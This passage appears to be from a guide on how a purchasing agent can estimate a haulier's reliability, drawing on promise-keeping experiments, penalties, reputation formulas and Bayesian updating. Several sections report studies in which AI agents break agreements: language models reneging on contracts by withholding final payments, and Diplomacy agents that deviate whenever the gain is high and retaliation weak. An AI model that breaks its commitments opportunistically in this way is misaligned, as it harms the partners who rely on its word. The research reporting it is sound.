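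A recipient who had received a promise would therefore expect about as much whether or not there had been a switch. If deciders care only about recipients' expectations, they should roll equally often for their own promisee and for someone else's, but if they care about keeping their own word, they should roll more often for their own.

| Decider and recipient | Deciders who rolled | Average belief about the recipient's expectation (0 to 1) |
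|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised this recipient | 73% | 0.80 |
| Decider had promised someone else, and this recipient had another person's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| Decider had promised someone else, and this recipient had no promise | 52% | 0.62 |
| Decider had talked to this recipient but made no promise | 52% | 0.60 |

The difference between 73% and 54% was statistically significant, but the difference in beliefs (0.80 and 0.76) was not. Another person's promise raised what deciders thought the recipient expected from 0.62 to 0.76, but had almost no effect on what they did. The last row makes it unlikely that deciders were simply kinder to somebody they had chatted with, although it covers only 75 decisions.

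Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. Guilt may still be part of the reason, since a person may feel guilty about breaking her word. His data also don't rule out some role for expectations. After he controlled for promises and switching, deciders who thought the recipient expected more were more likely to roll, but this could again reflect deciders who assumed that others could predict what they would do.

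About half of the deciders rolled for a recipient to whom they had promised nothing. Generosity or fairness probably explains much of this, and an agent can treat such motives as lowering T. Having promised the recipient raised the share who rolled by about 20 percentage points. If a haulier kept its word at the same 73% rate when it was able to, it would have to be able to come on more than about 96 Fridays in 100 for p to exceed the shop's threshold of 0.7.

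### Why expectations may matter more after a promise

Switching partners is an imperfect test of guilt aversion because it changes the recipient's expectations only by breaking the link between the recipient and the person who made the promise. Ederer and Stremitzer changed the expectations without breaking that link.

In the experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which one player sent a message and the recipient decided whether to take part. A random device then determined whether the sender could share any money. A reliable device made this possible five times in six, and an unreliable one only once in six. Both players knew which device was in use, but only the sender learned whether she could share. The experiment thus compared senders who had made the same promise and were equally able to keep it, but whose recipients had high or low hopes of receiving money.

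Senders who had promised to share gave an average of $7.08 out of a possible $12 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The 60-cent difference is small but statistically significant. Among senders who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people have conditional guilt aversion, meaning that they mind disappointing an expectation mainly when their own promise supports it. This would explain why the investors' messages to workers had no effect, because those workers had made no promise.

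The evidence for the "only after a promise" part is weaker, because senders again chose whether to promise. The study also found large differences between people. In a model fitted to the choices, just under half of the students showed no guilt aversion, so an average value of m may describe very few people.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results. One that kept Vanberg's game but varied the chance of a switch again favoured the preference for keeping one's word. Another, in which 226 students in Rome played Charness and Dufwenberg's game with partner switching added, suggested that what the partner expected mattered and who had made the promise did not. Workers who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for their own promisee and 70% of the time for somebody else's, which is not a significant difference. They rolled only 59% of the time for a new partner who had received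 no promise.

One possible reason is the way the players communicated. In Rome only the worker could write, and only once per round. In Jena both players wrote, and either might end up deciding, so many conversations resembled a deal in which each promised to roll if the other did. People may feel more personally bound by a deal than by a one-sided assurance. This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. The shop's booking is more like a deal, since the haulier promises to collect and the shop promises to pay.

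Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, measured both motives in one study. They asked people recruited online to imagine telling a seller that they would buy a product for $100, then finding the same product elsewhere for $85, so T was $15. In the scenario, participants had either promised to buy or said that they planned to but couldn't promise. They also learned how strongly the seller expected them to buy, and then rated how likely they were to buy from that seller.

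| | Seller is sure they won't buy | Seller thinks it is 50:50 | Seller is sure they will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Stated a plan but refused to promise | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

These are the average answers of the roughly 700 people who answered the control questions correctly. A promise and the seller's expectations each made a difference without the other. Expectations had a somewhat larger effect after a promise, adding 0.30, compared with 0.20 without one.

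The model behind the study can be simplified to

m = b + (a + c)e after a promise, and m = ae without one.

Here e is the strength of the promisee's expectation, from 0 to 1. The weight a reflects reluctance to disappoint anybody, b reflects the preference for keeping one's word, and c is the extra weight people give to an expectation when their own promise supports it. A partner may have any mixture of these motives.

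The participants described imaginary behaviour and were paid the same whatever they answered. The comparison is also between a promise and an explicit refusal to promise, so it probably exaggerates the difference between "we promise to come" and an ordinary "we'll be there". The order of the averages is more useful to an agent than their exact size.

### What to tell the partner, and whom to ask

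If expectations affect m, the agent can raise p by telling the haulier that the shop is relying on it. Ederer and Stremitzer also advise promisees to make their expectations salient. The experiments suggest doing this after the haulier has promised, since a message about one's hopes had little effect on its own. The haulier may discount what it hears because, as Mischkowski and colleagues note, a promisee has an incentive to overstate her expectations if doing so makes the other party more likely to perform. If the shop has turned down another lorry for Friday, saying so is more convincing than saying "we are counting on you".

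The same reasoning implies that the agent can lower p by showing doubt. If the agent books a backup and tells the haulier, the haulier may conclude that taking the better offer will let nobody down. The agent then has to estimate p again, because its first estimate applied to a haulier that believed the shop was depending on it.

Some people try not to find out what others expect of them. Michael and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could divide $10 with another person or take $9 and leave. Many paid the dollar to leave, but not when they learned that the other person didn't know there was any money to divide. A haulier that has promised a delivery and stops answering messages may be busy, or it may be avoiding a reminder that would make it harder to accept another customer's job.

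If partners keep promises because they care about keeping their word, the agent should pay more attention to who made the promise and how they worded it. Suppose a salesperson at the haulage firm promises the collection, but a dispatcher decides on Thursday where the lorry goes. The dispatcher is like Vanberg's switched deciders, who knew that somebody else had made a promise but rolled no more often than if the recipient had received none. In Rome such promises did influence deciders, so the agent can't assume that the dispatcher will ignore this one. It can avoid the question by asking the dispatcher to confirm the collection personally, in words that plainly commit the firm.

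The agent can first get an explicit promise from the person who will decide, then tell that person what the shop has staked on it. It is harder to say how far the agent should then raise p, because the participants in these experiments were mostly students deciding about a few dollars or euros, and none had an employer pressing them to take the better job. Vanberg's 20 percentage points are better treated as evidence that a personal promise can matter than as an amount to add to p for a haulage firm.

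### When a fine weakens other motives

The inequality adds its terms together, so a new penalty should always make a partner more likely to keep its promise, since it increases qF and leaves the other terms unchanged. A field study of Israeli day-care centres casts doubt on this.

When parents collected their children late from day-care centres, a teacher had to stay after closing time. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied what happened when centres introduced a fine for lateness. They studied ten private centres in Haifa, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper. Six introduced the fine and four served as a control group. Parents who were more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child. The preliminary draft (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes four weeks of counting late parents, then twelve weeks with the fine. The number of late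 parents rose significantly after the fine began and did not fall when the centres withdrew it.

A common interpretation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. In the inequality, m fell by more than qF rose. If a fine adds 20 to qF but reduces m by 30, a gain 10 smaller than before is enough to make the partner break the commitment.

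Gneezy and Rustichini themselves emphasise what parents learned from the fine. Parents' arrangements with the centres did not specify every consequence of being late, so a parent might have feared that the centre would eventually do something unpleasant. From a small fine, parents could infer that nothing worse would follow. On this explanation, parents lowered their estimate of the external penalties for lateness, and m need not have changed. It also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents didn't forget what they had learned.

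The design of the fine matters too. The website Living Economics objects that the charge was a flat rate, appeared on the ordinary monthly bill, and left hardly anybody knowing who had been late. A charge with these features looks very much like a price, so the study doesn't show that a large fine, or one with a public reprimand, would have had the same effect. The parents also hadn't made the kind of specific, personal promise that the laboratory experiments studied. Businesses are used to penalty clauses, so a haulier may have less internal motive to lose than a parent who is on friendly terms with the teacher.

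Simple addition is also a problem because m and R can overlap. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may use anticipated guilt as a rough guide to how much a breach would damage their reputation. If the haulier's owner feels uneasy about dropping the shop partly because others might hear of it, an agent that includes all of the unease in m and all of the reputational loss in R counts some of the owner's concern for reputation twice.

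The additive form is still a reasonable starting point, as long as the agent estimates m under the terms that will apply on Friday rather than treating it as a fixed trait of the partner. Suppose the haulier has turned down better offers for a year under an agreement with no penalty clause, and the shop now adds a modest penalty. When it adds qF to the m it inferred from that year, the agent should also widen its uncertainty about m and watch the next few collections for any change.

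## Calculating the effect of sanctions and future business

On Thursday another customer offers the haulier 300 more for Friday than it would earn from the shop's load, so T is 300. The shop's contract sets a penalty of 200 for a missed collection. The haulier thinks there is an even chance that the shop will enforce it, so qF is 0.5 × 200 = 100. The haulier also earns a profit of 40 a week from the shop. If it gives each week's profit 0.8 times the weight of the previous week's, losing that business would cost it V = 40 × 0.8/0.2 = 160. Nobody else would hear of the breach, so R is zero.

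The external costs of breaking the promise therefore come to 260, which is 40 less than the temptation. A haulier whose internal cost, m, is at least 40 collects the load, and one with a lower m takes the other job. Several changes would close the gap:

| Change | External costs | m needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 + 160 = 260 | 40 |
| The chance of enforcement rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 140 + 160 = 300 | 0 |
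| The discount factor rises from 0.8 to about 0.83 | 100 + 200 = 300 | 0 |
| A breach costs the haulier a public rating worth 60 | 100 + 160 + 60 = 320 | 0 |

The shop could also pay a bonus of 40 on collection, which would reduce the haulier's gain from going elsewhere to 260. Raising the penalty to 280 would work according to the calculation, but the day-care study suggests that m may change when the penalty does.

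To turn this into a probability, the agent must estimate how large m might be. Suppose it treats m as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and puts the probability that the haulier is able to come at 0.95. The chance that m is at least 40 is 0.6, so p is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the shop should book the backup. If the shop closes the gap, p rises to 0.95.

That estimate applies only if the other customer makes its offer, and on Tuesday the agent doesn't know whether it will. If the agent puts the chance of an offer at 0.3 and expects the haulier to be willing if none comes, the chance of willingness is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and p is about 0.84. An agent that always assumed the strongest temptation would turn down many promises worth relying on.

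### Deriving the value of future business

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight that the haulier gives to a profit next week compared with the same profit this week. At δ = 0.8, next week's 40 counts as 32, the following week's as 25.6, and so on. Adding all the later weeks gives

V = 40(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 40 × δ/(1 − δ) = 160.

Few firms would discount a payment this heavily for arriving a week later, so most of the discount reflects the chance that the arrangement will end for some other reason. If the shop has an 80% chance of needing another collection after each one, the haulier can expect four more, which at 40 each are again worth 160. The shop can therefore raise V by showing that it will need transport for months.

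The same formula comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between self-interested players. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a version in which two players each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator receives 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ), while defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

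1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

The 1 on the left is the temptation to defect. The right side is the value of future cooperation, since each later round of mutual defection lowers the player's payoff by 1.

V is 120 when δ is 0.75 and about 227 when δ is 0.85, so a small error in estimating how long the haulier expects the business to last can reverse the prediction. V also depends on what the shop would do after a breach. If it would return after four weeks, the haulier would lose about 94. If the haulier could fill the shop's weekly slot with another job worth 30, it would lose 10 a week instead of 40, and V would again be 40.

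### When future business stops protecting a promise

If both firms know that the shop will close after this Friday, V is zero and the external costs fall to 100. Only a haulier with an m of at least 200 would then refuse the other job.

A known closing date can also weaken earlier promises. If the shop expects the haulier to break its last promise, it will plan to book the backup that week whatever happens before then. That leaves no future business to withhold if the haulier breaks its promise in the second-last week, so V is zero that week too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week. This is why Tewolde and colleagues call it crucial that players don't know when a repeated game will end. This reasoning depends on the haulier expecting a tempting offer every week. If such offers are rare, the last Friday is still worth something to both firms, and part of V remains.

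*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) reports a last-round problem among language model agents that acted as customers and suppliers under contracts nobody enforced. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract without provocation in 90% of games against a supplier that kept its side for as long as the customer did. It typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. A partner that has behaved well through several instalments may therefore be much less reliable on the last one, so the agent should avoid leaving a large payment or delivery until the end.

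Future business also offers less protection if the partner can hide a breach. The haulier might take the other job and tell the shop that its lorry had broken down. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop would believe this, the business it expects to lose falls from 160 to 80. It may also think it is more likely to escape the penalty. Asking for a repair invoice or tracking data would make the excuse harder to use.

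A partner that can easily change its name can escape both V and R. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents can be started and shut down at will, so they may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. Suppose a haulier's booking agent could pay 50 to return to the freight exchange under a new name without being recognised. It would never lose more than 50 in future business and reputation combined, however much its old name was worth. The external costs would then be at most 150. The purchasing agent should tie its records to something expensive to replace, such as the haulier's company registration, or ask an unknown partner for a deposit.

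### What happened when agents could break contracts

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested these incentives on artificial agents playing the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They can agree on moves beforehand, then all move at once. A player's army can support another player's attack, so agreements are valuable, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep them.

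Kramár and colleagues started with neural networks that had learned from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The networks could play but not communicate, so the researchers added two ways for a pair of players to make a contract about the next turn. One let the pair agree on peace, which ruled out attacks on each other, and the other let them agree on the exact moves each would make. An agent judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it and estimating the players' chances of winning.

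When contracts were binding, agents that could make exact-move contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not make contracts. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56%.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break their contracts. A simple deviator made agreements but chose its moves as if it had made none. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the agreement, and broke it whenever the best available move gave it a better chance of winning than the best compliant move. Both did better than agents that always kept their contracts, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often.

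The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused all further agreements with any player that had broken a contract with them, so the deviator lost future cooperation, as the haulier would lose V. Others, called sanctioning agents, punished the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's, which is closer to imposing F. Refusing further agreements greatly reduced the advantage of deviating and sometimes removed it. Punishment worked even better, and when sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did.

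These deviators were easy to deter because they broke agreements for even a slight gain, often early in the game, and then suffered the consequences for many turns. So Kramár and colleagues designed a learned deviator that kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeded a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below a second threshold. They searched for the thresholds with which it won most often against six sanctioning agents.

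| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the learned deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions made almost all of its agreements truthful, and its remaining advantage was very small. But its two conditions amount to a high T and low external costs, and under those conditions it broke its word every time. A purchasing agent that set p at 0.998 for such a partner would predict nearly every turn correctly but miss the one that mattered most. The agent should re-estimate p when a partner receives an unusually good offer or when the shop becomes less able to respond.

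The population of sanctioning agents was also not completely stable when agents could learn. A sanctioning agent could gain slightly by breaking a contract itself at the right moment. It could also do better by leaving punishment to others, because an agent that is trying to reduce another's chance of winning sometimes passes over the best move for itself. If enough agents stopped punishing, breaking contracts would become advantageous again, and each remaining sanctioning agent would have more deviators to punish. Kramár and colleagues found that the population was only near an equilibrium, so the agents still had a small incentive to change their behaviour. They suggest that repeated play against the same opponents, reputation systems or courts might help to sustain cooperation.

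Diplomacy is also a fairly favourable setting for punishment because only one player can win, so damaging a deviator reduces the competition. The shop, however, gains nothing from the haulier's losses unless the haulier pays the penalty to the shop.

### Whether the shop would carry out its threats

The haulier's calculation took the chance of enforcement, q, as given, but q depends on whether the shop would gain by pursuing the penalty. Suppose a claim would cost the shop 180 in fees and staff time and would succeed with probability 0.8. The shop would recover 160 on average, and so lose 20 by claiming. A haulier that knows this has good reason to treat q as zero. The external costs then fall to 160, and the haulier needs an m of at least 140 to turn down the other job.

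The shop may still have a reason to claim if other hauliers are watching. A collection missed without warning leaves the shop 1,000 worse off than a kept promise, so claiming is worth a loss of 20 if it reduces the chance of a later failure like this by more than 2 percentage points. A shop that books transport every week could easily achieve that reduction, but one that rarely needs a lorry probably couldn't.

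Other shops would benefit from the example without paying for it. Tewolde and colleagues call this second-order free riding. A first-order free rider doesn't contribute to the common good, while a second-order free rider contributes but leaves others to punish those who don't. If every shop waits for another to pursue unreliable hauliers, the penalty clauses in their contracts will deter nobody. A freight exchange could solve this by collecting penalties itself and charging all its members for the service.

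The threat to stop using the haulier has a similar weakness. Relying on a haulier with a p of 0.8 is worth 200 a week to the shop, compared with 100 for the backup. If the shop still estimates p at 0.8 after a breach, dropping the haulier costs it 100 a week, so the haulier may expect the shop to relent. If the breach lowers the estimate below 0.7, the backup is the better choice, and the shop gains by carrying out its threat. A haulier with a long good record may face a weaker threat than a new one, because a single failure changes the shop's estimate less.

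In theory, two players' expectations of each other can make such threats credible. If the haulier expects the shop to stop relying on it, the haulier has no reason to reserve a lorry, and if the shop expects no lorry, its best response is to book the backup. Game theorists use the term "subgame perfect equilibrium" for a pattern of behaviour in which every threat would be worth carrying out. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can support cooperation in this way if the players are likely enough to meet again. But they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the threat can work but isn't guaranteed to. It is also hard to see why two firms shouldn't start cooperating again if both would gain from it.

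Language model agents seem willing to stop dealing with a partner that doesn't perform. When Sajja and Zimmermann paired models with a partner that broke the contract from the outset, the models breached in return in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of profit before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. But stopping saved these suppliers money, so the results don't show whether they would pay to punish a partner.

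### Putting a price on withdrawal

A contract can avoid some of these problems by letting either party withdraw if it pays the other a fixed penalty. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, analyse such contracts for software agents. A very high penalty makes the contract practically binding, while a contract without penalties hardly commits anyone. They call these levelled commitment contracts because the parties choose the level of commitment by setting each party's penalty.

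The usual alternative is a contingency contract, which specifies in advance what happens in various circumstances. It might excuse the haulier if its lorry breaks down or a road closes. Sandholm and Lesser point out that the parties may not know everything that could happen, that the number of combinations they would have to cover grows very quickly, and that a party may lie about an event only it can observe. With a withdrawal fee, the shop doesn't have to know whether the lorry has broken down, because the haulier pays the same amount either way.

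Suppose the haulier may withdraw until Thursday evening by paying the shop 300, and the shop can still book the backup then. If the haulier withdraws, the shop gets 100 from using the backup and 300 from the haulier, for a total of 400, the same as from a kept promise. Leaving aside V, R and m, the haulier withdraws only for a job worth more than 300 extra. If another job is worth 350 extra, the haulier gains 50 by withdrawing and the shop loses nothing.

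The size of the fee matters because, at 200, the haulier would accept an offer of 250, gaining 50 while the shop lost 100. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that a withdrawal can reduce the parties' combined payoff in this way. A withdrawal on Friday afternoon, when it is too late to book the backup, would cost the shop 1,000, so the fee should rise as the collection approaches. Sandholm and Lesser allow for penalties that change over time, although their analysis keeps them fixed.

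A withdrawal fee can make a less reliable haulier the better one to use. Suppose that it comes with probability 0.65, withdraws in time and pays the 300 with probability 0.30, and fails without warning with probability 0.05. Relying on it is worth

0.65 × 400 + 0.30 × 400 − 0.05 × 600 = 350.

Under an ordinary promise, the same p of 0.65 was worth only 50. The threshold of 0.7 was based on every failure costing the shop 600, but most failures now cost it nothing. The agent should estimate the chances of a paid withdrawal and a silent failure separately, and should not log a paid withdrawal as a broken promise.

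Predicting when a partner will withdraw is harder than comparing its new offer with the fee, because each party would prefer the other to withdraw first. Suppose the haulier has a new offer worth an extra 310, so it would gain 10 by withdrawing now and paying the 300 fee. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the shop will cancel and pay a fee of 100, in which case the haulier would gain 310 + 100 = 410. If the new offer stays open, waiting is worth 0.2 × 410 = 82 on average, which is more than 10. The haulier therefore waits, and if the shop doesn't cancel, the haulier may end up collecting a load that it would have paid to avoid.

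Sandholm and Lesser show that, despite such tactics, the option to withdraw can increase both parties' expected payoffs and allow some deals that neither would accept under a fully binding contract. Their model assumes that the parties care only about average results and that each faces uncertain outside offers. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that different withdrawal procedures give the same expected total payoff when the price and penalties are set optimally for each procedure. This no longer holds if the parties care about risk, so a small shop that fears a large loss would still need to examine the procedure closely.

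A low withdrawal fee makes a haulier's promise less informative about whether it can do the work. Sandholm and Lesser consider it an advantage that an agent can accept work before checking that it can do it, because it can withdraw later. A haulier with a low fee may therefore have promised Friday's lorry to other customers as well as the shop. The agent should ask whether the haulier has reserved a lorry before treating its acceptance as evidence that one is available.

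### Automatic enforcement

If a program carries out an agreement, nobody has to decide whether a penalty is worth pursuing. Wyse and colleagues compared enforced and unenforced agreements between language model agents in a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with two green chips and the rest in one other colour, so a player often needs the other's help. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left.

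In the main version of the game, a player could promise to pay for a later move by its partner, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. Across six models, each playing against a copy of itself, players failed to keep 32% of these promises when the partner tried to use them. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have come from running out of chips, since the measure counts promises that players couldn't keep as well as those they chose not to keep.

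The models then negotiated a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model converted the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. In another, the contract remained an ordinary conversation, and the judge read it each turn to decide whether it covered a move. Contracts in code increased the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

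On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and only 46% with one in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. Models with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional trades, often reasoning that the contract already gave them what they needed. So enforcement can make the promised action nearly certain without making the plan succeed. For example, a payment platform can guarantee the haulier's penalty even if nobody has arranged to open the shop's gate.

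CT-Bench tested each model on short, separate games, nearly always once per board, so it provides little evidence about long relationships. Tewolde and colleagues compared enforcement with repetition and reputation directly. They gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 four games in which each player gains by defecting although everyone would do better if all cooperated. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and tested the following arrangements:

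- Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and could see how a new partner had behaved. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated.
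- Under contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on what each of them did, and the game enforced these payments.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediation rules and contracts. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 |
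| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The margins of error are wide, especially for repetition and reputation, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players, yet the models cooperated much more under some of these mechanisms than others.

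Repetition did much better after simulated selection, which started with equal shares of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those that scored well. Its average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99, while mediation and contracts also came very close to 1. With no arrangement, selection reduced the payoff to 0.02. Future business therefore seems to be a strong incentive among partners that understand it, but a few partners that don't can lower the payoff for everyone.

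Changing the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't rule out using δ to predict behaviour, because all the values tested are above the 0.5 that cooperation requires in that game. The experiment doesn't show what such models would do near the threshold, where the haulier is.

The results for reputation give a clearer reason for caution, because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A good record can't motivate anyone to keep promises if it brings no better treatment. In the haulier's calculation, a public rating is worth 60 only if losing it would cost the haulier that much business. Before the agent includes R, it should check whether other customers on the freight exchange use the ratings to choose hauliers.

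Machine partners may also need to be told that their conduct now can affect future business. When Sajja and Zimmermann forbade models to break contracts unprovoked, or told them that they would deal with the same party again, the share of games with a breach fell from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents working through a series of tasks negotiated for time on a shared computer. Some kept earlier deals to their own disadvantage, citing reputation or reciprocity, but only when their memory lasted from one task to the next. Mainly recent frontier models did this. If the haulier's booking agent starts every conversation with no record of the last, the purchasing agent should include in its message the remaining schedule of collections and what the shop will do if the haulier misses one.

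## Inferring a partner's motives from its record and reputation

The agent has to infer m, the strength of the haulier's own reluctance to break a promise, from the haulier's earlier promises, other customers' reports and, to a small extent, the haulier's messages.

### Counting kept and broken promises

The simplest way to use a log of promises is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, propose a formula for doing this in online markets. It treats the partner's long-run rate of keeping promises as an unknown number between 0 and 1. It starts from a uniform prior, which means that every rate is equally likely before any evidence comes in. After r kept promises and s broken ones, the possible rates follow a beta distribution, whose average is

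p = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Suppose the shop's log contains eight kept promises and two broken ones, after the agent has excluded promises that were released or whose conditions weren't met. Then p = 9/12 = 0.75, which is enough to rely on the haulier. The raw rate is 0.8, but the formula moves estimates based on short records towards 0.5. A haulier that has kept its only promise gets 2/3, and one with no record gets 1/2.

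Ten promises leave a lot of uncertainty. The beta distribution gives a probability of about 31% that the haulier's true rate is below 0.7. This uncertainty doesn't affect the decision about one Friday, because the expected payoff depends only on the average. But one more broken promise would lower p to 9/13, or about 0.69, and reverse the decision.

A haulier may change its behaviour, for instance under a new owner, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor that gives older outcomes less weight. Suppose each outcome counts for 10% less every time a new one arrives. Then p is 0.79 if the two broken promises are the oldest in the log, but 0.66 if they are the latest, in which case the shop should book the backup. Forgetting at this rate also means that even a perfect record can't raise p above 11/12, or about 0.92, because the weighted outcomes never add up to more than ten promises.

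The counts don't have to be whole numbers. If the lorry comes late but the shop loses little, the agent can add 0.5 to each count. It can also give valuable loads more weight, so a haulier can't earn a high rating from trivial jobs alone.

A broken promise may deserve more weight than a kept one. In *Estimating Trust from Agents' Interactions via Commitments*, Kalia, Zhang and Singh (2014) let the weights vary from one truster to another. Each truster has five parameters: the starting values of the good and bad counts, the amount a kept promise adds to the good count, the amount a broken promise adds to the bad count, and a number that divides neutral experiences between the two counts. If the starting values and the amounts are all 1, the result is 0.75, as before. If a broken promise adds 2 instead, the result is 9/14, or about 0.64.

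To test whether fitting these parameters to individuals improved predictions, Kalia and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to read emails from the Enron corpus, a collection of one company's emails, and rate the trust between senders and recipients from 0 to 1. Because the original emails rarely mentioned kept or broken promises, the researchers added invented sentences about them. The individually fitted version had the lowest median error, 0.162, but its average error was not significantly lower than that of the alternatives. The test compared the formula only with the students' opinions about trust and did not check whether anyone later kept a promise.

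Kalia, Murukannaiah and Singh's *TRACE* criticises estimates that rely mainly on commitments and leave out other factors, especially risk and emotions. Such estimates also leave out what the haulier stood to gain by breaking each promise, which is a more serious omission when predicting whether the haulier will keep its word.

### Taking temptation into account

Suppose there are only two types of haulier. A dutiful haulier keeps 95% of its promises whatever other customers offer, and fails on the rest because of accidents such as breakdowns. An opportunist also keeps 95% of its promises when the external costs of breaking them exceed the temptation, but only 10% when the temptation is larger, as with Thursday's offer of 300 against external costs of 260. A promise is "tempted" if the temptation to break it exceeds the external costs.

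The agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that the haulier is dutiful. With no record, the chance that it keeps a tempted promise is

p = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

The agent can use Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each type of haulier. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that a haulier of that type would have produced the record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

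Now suppose that nobody else wanted the lorry on the eight Fridays when the haulier came, and that it had a better offer on both Fridays when it didn't. Each type keeps an untempted promise with the same probability, 0.95, so the eight kept promises cancel out of the calculation. A dutiful haulier would break two tempted promises with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and an opportunist with probability 0.90² = 0.81. The probability that the haulier is dutiful is therefore

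(0.6 × 0.0025) / (0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.81) ≈ 0.005.

The chance that the partner keeps the next promise it is tempted to break is 0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.10, or about 0.10. Counting the same ten outcomes gave an estimate of 0.75.

If the log instead contains a single promise, which the haulier kept under temptation, the probability that it is dutiful is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93,

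and p for the next tempted promise is 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.10, or about 0.89. One kept promise of this sort is better evidence than any number of untempted ones.

| Record | Chance that the haulier is dutiful | p for the next tempted promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Eight kept, all untempted | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Eight kept untempted, two broken tempted | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| One broken tempted | 0.08 | 0.17 |
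| One kept tempted | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Three kept tempted, one broken tempted | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Promises that the haulier kept when it would not have gained by breaking them are evidence that it can get a lorry to the shop on time, but they provide almost no evidence about m.

The simple count is still useful when future Fridays resemble past ones. If the haulier gets a better offer on two Fridays in ten, as in the log, its overall chance of coming is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, which is close to the 0.75 from counting. If better offers arrive on three Fridays in ten, the chance falls just below 0.7. If the agent learns on Thursday that another customer has made a better offer, it should put the chance at 0.10.

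The agent often won't know which promises the haulier was tempted to break. Suppose it knows only that there was a 30% chance of temptation each time. An opportunist would then keep a promise with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, so each kept promise is slight evidence that the haulier is dutiful. With eight kept and two broken, the probability p that the haulier keeps its next promise when tempted is about 0.38. The agent would put p at 0.10 if it knew when the offers came, so it is worth looking up what lorries were earning on the freight exchange on each of those Fridays.

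The values 0.6, 0.95 and 0.10 are assumptions, but some of the conclusions don't depend on them much. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the haulier is dutiful, two broken tempted promises still reduce p to about 0.12. The assumption that the two failures are independent matters more. If a single breakdown would keep a dutiful haulier's lorry off the road on both Fridays, the chance that the haulier misses both is 0.05 rather than 0.0025, and p is about 0.17 with the original starting value of 0.6.

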